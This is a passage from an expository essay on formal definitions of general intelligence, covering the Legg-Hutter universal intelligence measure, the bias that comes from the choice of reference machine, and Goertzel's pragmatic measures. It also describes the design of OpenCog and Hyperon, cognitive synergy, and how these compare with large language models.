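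Software allows a more direct method. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Shane Legg and Joel Veness estimated universal intelligence by sampling. They generated random programs in a minimal programming language, used each as an environment for a limited number of steps and averaged the rewards that an agent collected. Short programs appear more often in such a sample, so simpler environments get more weight, as the measure requires. Among the agents they tested, Monte Carlo AIXI did better than several standard learners that keep tables of past results. The same procedure would work for Π if someone supplied a ν and a γ to sample from. Legg and Veness had to choose a programming language, but the universal prior then gave them a way to generate environments.

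### Who chooses the priors

Υ depends on the choice of reference machine, the universal Turing machine on which program length is measured. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one constrains which machines are allowed. For example, suppose a machine runs a game of tic-tac-toe when its program is the single bit 0, and treats anything after ten 1s as a program for an ordinary universal machine. It is still universal, because it can run every program with ten extra bits. But tic-tac-toe now has a weight of 1/2 and all other environments together have at most about 1/1000, so Υ almost entirely measures skill at tic-tac-toe.

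Hibbard also adapted the measure to finite state machines, environments with a limited number of states and a table that lists what each action does in each state. He considered environments that never return to an earlier state and gave equal weight to all those of the same size. Every agent, even one that acts at random, then has the same intelligence, equal to the average of the possible rewards. This is because each action leads to a part of the table the agent has never seen, where every reward is equally likely, so nothing it has learned helps. For learning to improve an agent's score, the measure has to give more weight to orderly environments.

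Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter went further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), proving that the choice of reference machine can determine how AIXI acts. For prediction, the choice hardly matters, since changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. But for any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, one can construct a universal machine whose shortest programs describe environments that behave normally while the agent follows the policy and give zero reward forever once it deviates. AIXI with this prior does nothing, as long as it expects more than a tiny amount of reward from doing nothing. A predictor would see the data that correct such a mistaken prior, but AIXI would have to act to see them, and it never does.

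An agent that does nothing has a Υ close to the maximum on the same machine. An AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum when a different machine is used to define the test. Leike and Hutter concluded that universal intelligence is subjective, though as late as 2012 Hutter had called the measure "formal, objective". The result also gives reason to doubt that AIXI would approach the highest possible Π with experience, because with a bad enough prior it never gathers that experience.

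The theorem removes the main reason for thinking that Υ avoids the choice of priors that Goertzel makes openly. Both measures are relative to such a choice, but stating the priors explicitly, as Goertzel asks, lets critics see what to dispute. His priors are still a choice, and a manufacturer could give almost any product a high Π by putting all the weight on environments that suit it. A claim about a system's pragmatic general intelligence is therefore uninformative until someone states ν and γ.

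Defenders of Υ can answer that the bad machines are contrived. Nobody would write a programming language in which eternal punishment for moving is one of the shortest programs, and someone who fixes a simple language in advance has much less room to favor a particular agent than someone who picks tasks by hand. This is a good practical argument, but it would be better if there were an agreed test of which machine is simple, and the reference machine is itself supposed to define simplicity. José Hernández-Orallo gave a short talk at AGI-10, the conference where Goertzel presented his measures, on an environment class he described in the title as "(hopefully) Unbiased", according to the conference programme (2010).

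Goertzel and colleagues anticipated a related objection, that Π adds nothing because one can already bias Υ by changing its machine. They replied that the weights in a universal prior always decay exponentially, while ν might decay at some other rate, and left the matter for further study. This reply is weaker than it sounds because, although the weights fall exponentially with program length, the number of possible programs grows exponentially too. A clearer difference is that every universal prior gives some weight to every computable environment, whereas ν can rule most of them out.

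The book leaves open what ν and γ should be for everyday human life, which it calls a critical question. Goertzel had sketched one candidate, the Embodied Communication Prior, in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009). *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says there is still no mature formal theory of generality because nobody has a way to quantify the challenges and environments, which Goertzel's formulas represent with symbols.

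### Whose goals

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist who has also written with Goertzel, objected to definitions of this kind, arguing that the concept of a goal is subjective. One observer may see a man failing to fix a car, while another sees him succeeding in avoiding his family. At the extreme, by this reasoning, any agent, even a rock, perfectly achieves the goal of doing exactly what it does.

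Goertzel's formalism partly answers this objection, since the tester assigns the goals and nobody has to infer them from the agent's behavior. The rock's goal is then one of many, and γ can give it almost no weight. But choosing γ still requires judging which goals are worth having. Goertzel and colleagues also make a concession that supports Loosemore's objection. If a woman's goals are true love, world peace and proving interesting theorems, she defines them herself, and only she knows whether she has achieved them. They saw no clear way to define intelligence for a system with no explicit goals, except by comparing it with a theoretical system that has some.

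*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) starts from the definitions of Goertzel and of Legg and Hutter, and questions the whole idea of defining general intelligence by the achievement of goals. It looks instead at how intelligent agents form. Goertzel has since largely accepted this view. In his 2021 review, he describes intelligence as open-ended and says that no single number or set of numbers captures it. He keeps the 2010 measures as a formalization of one aspect of intelligence, skill at achieving goals.

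### Later uses

Most of the later work that uses the definitions is Goertzel's own. The 2021 review restates all three but doesn't calculate any of them for an actual system. Similar ideas have appeared elsewhere, though they don't clearly draw on his work. In *A pragmatic metric for Artificial General Intelligence*, lorepieri (2022) proposed a heuristic "PGI index", short for pragmatic general intelligence, because existing definitions gave no usable way to evaluate intelligence. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026) describes intelligence in terms of how complex a domain is and how uniformly an agent succeeds across it. Uniform success is close to what Goertzel wanted breadth to measure, but here an agent that fails uniformly would get no credit for uniformity.

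Goertzel has used the definitions more to design systems than to score them. Goertzel and Monroe argue in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that any general intelligence with limited resources will combine general principles, such as Solomonoff's method of prediction, with specific structures that mirror the tasks and environments it developed in. If so, a designer who knows roughly what ν and γ are for a household robot also knows something about what to build into it.

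## How OpenCog was designed for limited resources

Goertzel's argument for building such knowledge into a machine starts with the fact that a search method works better in some environments than in others. Evolutionary program learning, for example, makes small changes to programs and keeps the versions that work better. This is much faster than trying every program if small changes to a good program often produce another good one. But with a combination lock, learning that 4-7-1 fails doesn't help predict whether 4-7-2 will work, so an evolutionary method does no better than trying every code in order, and it wastes time on bookkeeping.

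In his 2021 review, Goertzel argues that specialized methods are probably of little use on average across all computable goals and environments, because in many of them they only waste time compared with brute force. He gives no proof, and the answer depends on how the average is weighted. Hibbard's equally weighted environments, where learning didn't help at all, are an extreme case. To design real machines, though, Goertzel needs only his other claim, that these methods can help in the world people live in. The designer then has to know which regularities that world has.

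### From communication to kinds of memory

Goertzel responded in 2009 with the Embodied Communication Prior, which gives more weight to simpler goals and environments. It measures simplicity by how easily embodied agents in a community can communicate a goal or environment to one another, rather than by program length. "Bring me the blue mug" gets a high weight because creatures with hands and eyes can easily say and demonstrate it, although a program that fully specified mugs, hands and kitchens would be enormous. A short program whose output looks like static gets a high weight under the universal prior, but people who saw only the output would struggle to describe it.

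Goertzel then added assumptions about the statistical structure of communicated knowledge. He arrived at a mind with separate but interacting memory systems for five kinds of knowledge: declarative (facts), procedural (skills), sensory and episodic (perceptions and events), attentional (what deserves notice) and intentional (goals). This result depends heavily on the added assumptions, because ease of communication alone does not determine how many memory systems a mind should have.

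He also holds that different kinds of knowledge tend to need different learning methods. A robot can learn from one sentence that the mug is in the cupboard, but it needs practice to carry a full mug without spilling. This is the step in the argument most open to dispute, because one sufficiently general method might learn both kinds.

Each method faces its own combinatorial explosion, because the numbers of possible inference chains and possible programs both grow exponentially with length. Goertzel's remedy is cognitive synergy, the principle that different learning processes must share intermediate results and help one another when stuck. He suggested that any advanced general intelligence with feasible computing resources might need it.

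*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) expressed the idea by comparing how much computation different routes to a conclusion take. Suppose a logical reasoner would need 500 units of computation to reach a conclusion. Translating the problem into a form that evolutionary learning can use takes 5 units, solving it there takes 40, and translating the answer back takes another 5. The detour takes 50 units, a tenth of the direct route. Goertzel conjectured that, where there is synergy, such detours often take much less computation. He also conjectured that two processes help each other most when they are similar enough to translate partial results with little computation but different enough to get stuck on different problems. He did not prove either conjecture.

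### The parts of OpenCog

OpenCog keeps its knowledge in the Atomspace, a large network of nodes and links that Goertzel calls Atoms. The Atomspace is a metagraph, a generalized graph whose links can join more than two items, and it can hold facts, programs, goals and records of events. The learning processes all read from and write to it, so one can continue another's unfinished work. AIXItl's programs work separately, without a shared store of this kind.

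Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is OpenCog's reasoning component. It gives each statement a strength, which is its probability, and a confidence, which reflects the amount of evidence. PLN can work forward from interesting premises or backward from a question. It reasons about the world for as long as the system runs and accepts conclusions that are merely probable, whereas AIXItl uses logic only for its initial proof check.

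MOSES, the evolutionary program learner, grows several populations of programs, each from its own seed. Within a population, it mutates and combines programs and models what the good ones have in common. It then copies the successful populations and deletes the failing ones. AIXItl will find any good program that fits its limits and has a short enough proof, whereas MOSES may never get close to one.

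The pattern miner searches the Atomspace for frequent or surprising structures by extending small patterns one piece at a time. Other processes form new concepts by clustering or blending existing ones. AIXItl has no separate step for finding patterns or forming concepts, so any program that needs them has to find or form them itself.

Economic attention allocation (ECAN) allocates the computer's resources. Each Atom has a short-term importance, which attracts processor time, and a long-term importance, which keeps it in working memory (RAM). Importance spreads along links, and a forgetting process removes Atoms whose long-term importance is too low. Goertzel (2021), in *Patterns of Cognition*, writes that calculating the best allocation would be "insanely expensive", so OpenCog spreads importance using a crude rule that takes little computation. By contrast, AIXItl allows every admitted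 program up to t steps in every cycle.

### Fetching a mug

Hyperon, OpenCog's redesigned successor, organizes these processes to learn rules of the form "context and procedure lead to goal". The context is a pattern in what the system observes, and the procedure is a program it can run. The system tends to choose procedures that, according to its rules, will probably achieve its goals in the current context.

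Suppose a household robot's goal is to bring its owner a mug. It has a rule whose context is a mug on the kitchen table and whose procedure is to walk there, grasp the mug and carry it back. The rule has worked in 9 of 10 attempts, so its strength is 0.9. But this morning the table is empty, and the robot has to work out where the mug is.

PLN reasons backward from this question. If the robot knows 10,000 facts, there are about 50 million pairs of premises to try, which is too many for PLN to search. ECAN can narrow the search. The mug has high short-term importance because it is part of the current goal, and some of this importance spreads to linked Atoms, such as those for breakfast, the dishwasher and the cupboard. If 40 facts are in focus, there are only 780 pairs.

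If PLN still finds nothing useful, it can call on the pattern miner, which searches the records of earlier mornings and finds that the mug is usually in the cupboard after the dishwasher has run. PLN adds this as a premise, combines it with the stored fact that the dishwasher ran last night, and concludes that the mug is probably in the cupboard.

The robot has never opened this cupboard, so it also needs a new procedure. MOSES starts from the program for opening the fridge, but every variation it tries pulls the door outward and fails. PLN helps by inferring from the visible rails that the door slides, so MOSES limits its search to sideways movements and soon finds a program that works. The robot stores a new rule and adjusts the rule's strength after further attempts.

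AIXItl would use one search for the whole task, and with high enough limits, one of its programs might fetch the mug. It wouldn't need to divide knowledge into kinds, but the robot would have to wait for a full pass through the programs before every movement. OpenCog takes little computation in this example because each process has a useful hint ready when another needs it. If the hints were usually wrong or took a lot of computation to translate, sharing them would just add to the work.

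### Connecting OpenCog with AIXItl

OpenCog's design did not develop as neatly as the argument from the human world implies. Goertzel and his colleagues had published accounts of MOSES and PLN by 2008, before the paper on the Embodied Communication Prior. In a blog post, *Toward a General Theory of Feasible General Intelligence* (2011), Goertzel wrote that OpenCog was "not derived from" his formal theory, and that he had created it independently, guided by many of the same intuitions.

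Goertzel said he was working from two directions, designing a concrete system while developing an abstract theory, and hoped the two would meet. He could then use the theory to work out how to improve OpenCog, though he said this was "only rather weakly true right now". He thought a year of concentrated theoretical work might be enough, but he was spending perhaps 5% of his time on it.

Ten years later, in *Patterns of Cognition*, Goertzel tried to connect the two by describing OpenCog's algorithms as discrete decision systems, which at each stage take an action, receive an immediate reward and move from one state to another. When PLN reasons forward, the state is a set of statements rated by how interesting they are. The action is to draw a conclusion from chosen premises, and the reward is what the system learns about where to find interesting statements. In evolutionary learning, the state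 is a population of programs and the action adds a new one. In ECAN, the action moves some importance from one Atom to a neighbor.

AIXItl also fits this description, and Goertzel regards OpenCog's algorithms as scaled-down versions of it. These algorithms save computation by building new candidates out of old ones. This works only if combining two promising candidates is much more likely to give a promising result than choosing at random. Suppose one in a million programs is promising, compared with one in a hundred combinations of two promising programs. Once the system has a few promising programs, it needs about a hundred attempts to find another instead of a million. Codes for a combination lock don't meet this condition. AIXItl doesn't need the condition to hold because it searches exhaustively.

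This condition makes clear what OpenCog gives up for speed. The claim that OpenCog is related to AIXItl is weaker, since states, actions and rewards can also describe a chess engine or a delivery company's route planner. Goertzel says the common framework gives little direct help in implementing the algorithms efficiently, though it may guide analysis that leads to efficient implementations.

Goertzel's 2021 review compares the design of OpenCog to program specialization, which makes a general program faster by fixing some of its inputs. For example, a program that raises x to any power n can become x·x·x if n is always 3. OpenCog's designers would likewise start from a universal algorithm and specialize it for particular kinds of knowledge and situations. He says that no automatic tool can yet do this for something so complex. An AGI could, but until one exists, human designers must do the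 first round "by hand". The comparison explains where the designers' judgment comes in, but it doesn't show that starting from AIXItl would lead them to PLN or MOSES.

### Where the 2021 theorems apply

*Patterns of Cognition* also adapts two theorems by the computer scientists Mu and Oliveira that give conditions under which a step-by-step procedure does as well as generating every combination and picking the best. One covers greedy search, which takes the best available option at each step. Goertzel interprets its main condition as requiring a convex objective, roughly one where a local best is also the overall best. He acknowledges that nearly all real applications of evolutionary programming violate this condition, although greedy search may still be a useful heuristic.

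The other theorem covers methods that split a problem into smaller ones. Goertzel concludes from it that an algorithm can work through the metagraph in two organized passes, reusing earlier results, if its operations are mutually associative, meaning that how they are grouped does not affect the result. Merging clusters meets this condition because the same items end up together in any grouping. Ordinary implication fails it because, when A, B and C are all false, "(A implies B) implies C" is false but "A implies (B implies C)" is true. Goertzel therefore recommends rewriting PLN's rules as two-way equivalences, which are associative. Once the rules carry probabilities, the equivalences are associative only if the probabilities are suitably independent.

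The proofs also assume that the metagraph stays the same while an algorithm works through it. But in a running OpenCog system, the processes keep adding conclusions to it for one another to use, which is the point of cognitive synergy. Goertzel calls the assumption a serious limitation, though he expects the changes to be insignificant in many cases. He hasn't yet worked out a version of the theory for a changing metagraph. Even where all the assumptions hold, the theorems don't put a limit on how much computation a difficult problem will take.

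### What OpenCog and Hyperon have demonstrated

OpenCog followed two earlier systems, Webmind (1997–2001) and the Novamente Cognition Engine (2001–2008). By 2009, a partial implementation was controlling pets in virtual worlds and drawing new conclusions from relations extracted from text. *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2011) discussed how OpenCog's learning algorithms helped one another control virtual agents and robots. It presented the hypothesis that cognitive synergy might serve as a foundation for advanced AGI.

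These applications show that the parts can run together on ordinary computers, which AIXItl cannot do. To show that synergy makes them effective, researchers would have to run the same system on the same tasks with and without sharing, and compare the successes and the computation used. In 2017, Goertzel wrote that clustering and concept blending clearly had significant synergy, but that nobody had yet studied it systematically. He wrote in his 2021 review that experiments with all these systems had aimed more at understanding AGI than at impressive practical results.

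*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a distributed Atomspace, which spreads the metagraph over several machines. The prototype held 300 million Atoms on five servers and ran simple AI algorithms. The paper describes its response times as encouraging but gives no figures. The test covered storage and retrieval, and did not compare Hyperon's learning or reasoning with any other system's. The paper names two main challenges: scaling the metagraph to hold at least as much information as large language models absorb, and avoiding the brittleness of hand-written symbols and rules.

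### Comparison with large trained networks

The leading AI models of late 2026 are large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, often with further training by reinforcement learning. In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues wrote that they expected human-level AGI to defy "simplistic cognitive architectures (like current LLMs or anything centered on these)". They argued that human-level intelligence has many interdependent dimensions, and believed Hyperon had the necessary breadth. Hyperon can also include language models, by letting the rest of the system query a neural network as if it were part of the Atomspace.

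This is a strong claim because "anything centered on these" includes LLM agents with tools and external memory, as well as LLMs on their own. Such systems have become far more capable since 2023 while keeping a trained network at the center. This is evidence against the claim, though it doesn't settle how far the approach can go. Hyperon would need results on similarly broad tasks for the evidence in its favor to be comparable.

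*What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) partly supports Goertzel. Bennett expects AGI to combine several tools and principles, and he lists Hyperon among the hybrid architectures. He argues that large networks need too many examples and too much energy, and that models like GPT-4 will always struggle with novelty. GPT-4 is now a poor guide to what large networks can do, but the data and energy needed to train them still matter in a dispute about limited resources. Bennett also warns that hybrids risk being ad hoc if no strong theory guides the combination.

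Another argument is that prediction training already approximates the universal induction behind AIXI. A language model assigns a probability p to each next token, a word or piece of a word, and training reduces the average of −log₂ p. The value −log₂ p is the number of bits an ideal code based on the model's predictions would need to record the token, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1024 takes 10. Training therefore trains the network to compress its data. Solomonoff's predictor is an ideal for the same task because its total code length exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant.

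The resemblance is limited because training adjusts one network's parameters a little at a time instead of weighing every program, so Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't apply. The network also does a limited amount of computation for each token. AIXI has to choose actions as well as predict, which is one reason developers add reinforcement learning and search.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't favor Hutter on every point. Networks learn from text, images and code that people chose to produce, so their training favors regularities that matter to people. Text records what a community of embodied agents found worth communicating, which is close to what Goertzel wanted from the Embodied Communication Prior. The success of these networks supports his view that specializing in the human world helps. But they get much of that specialization from data, whereas OpenCog's designers supplied it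 by hand. Goertzel also expected different kinds of knowledge to need different methods, but the same training method works for facts, images and code.
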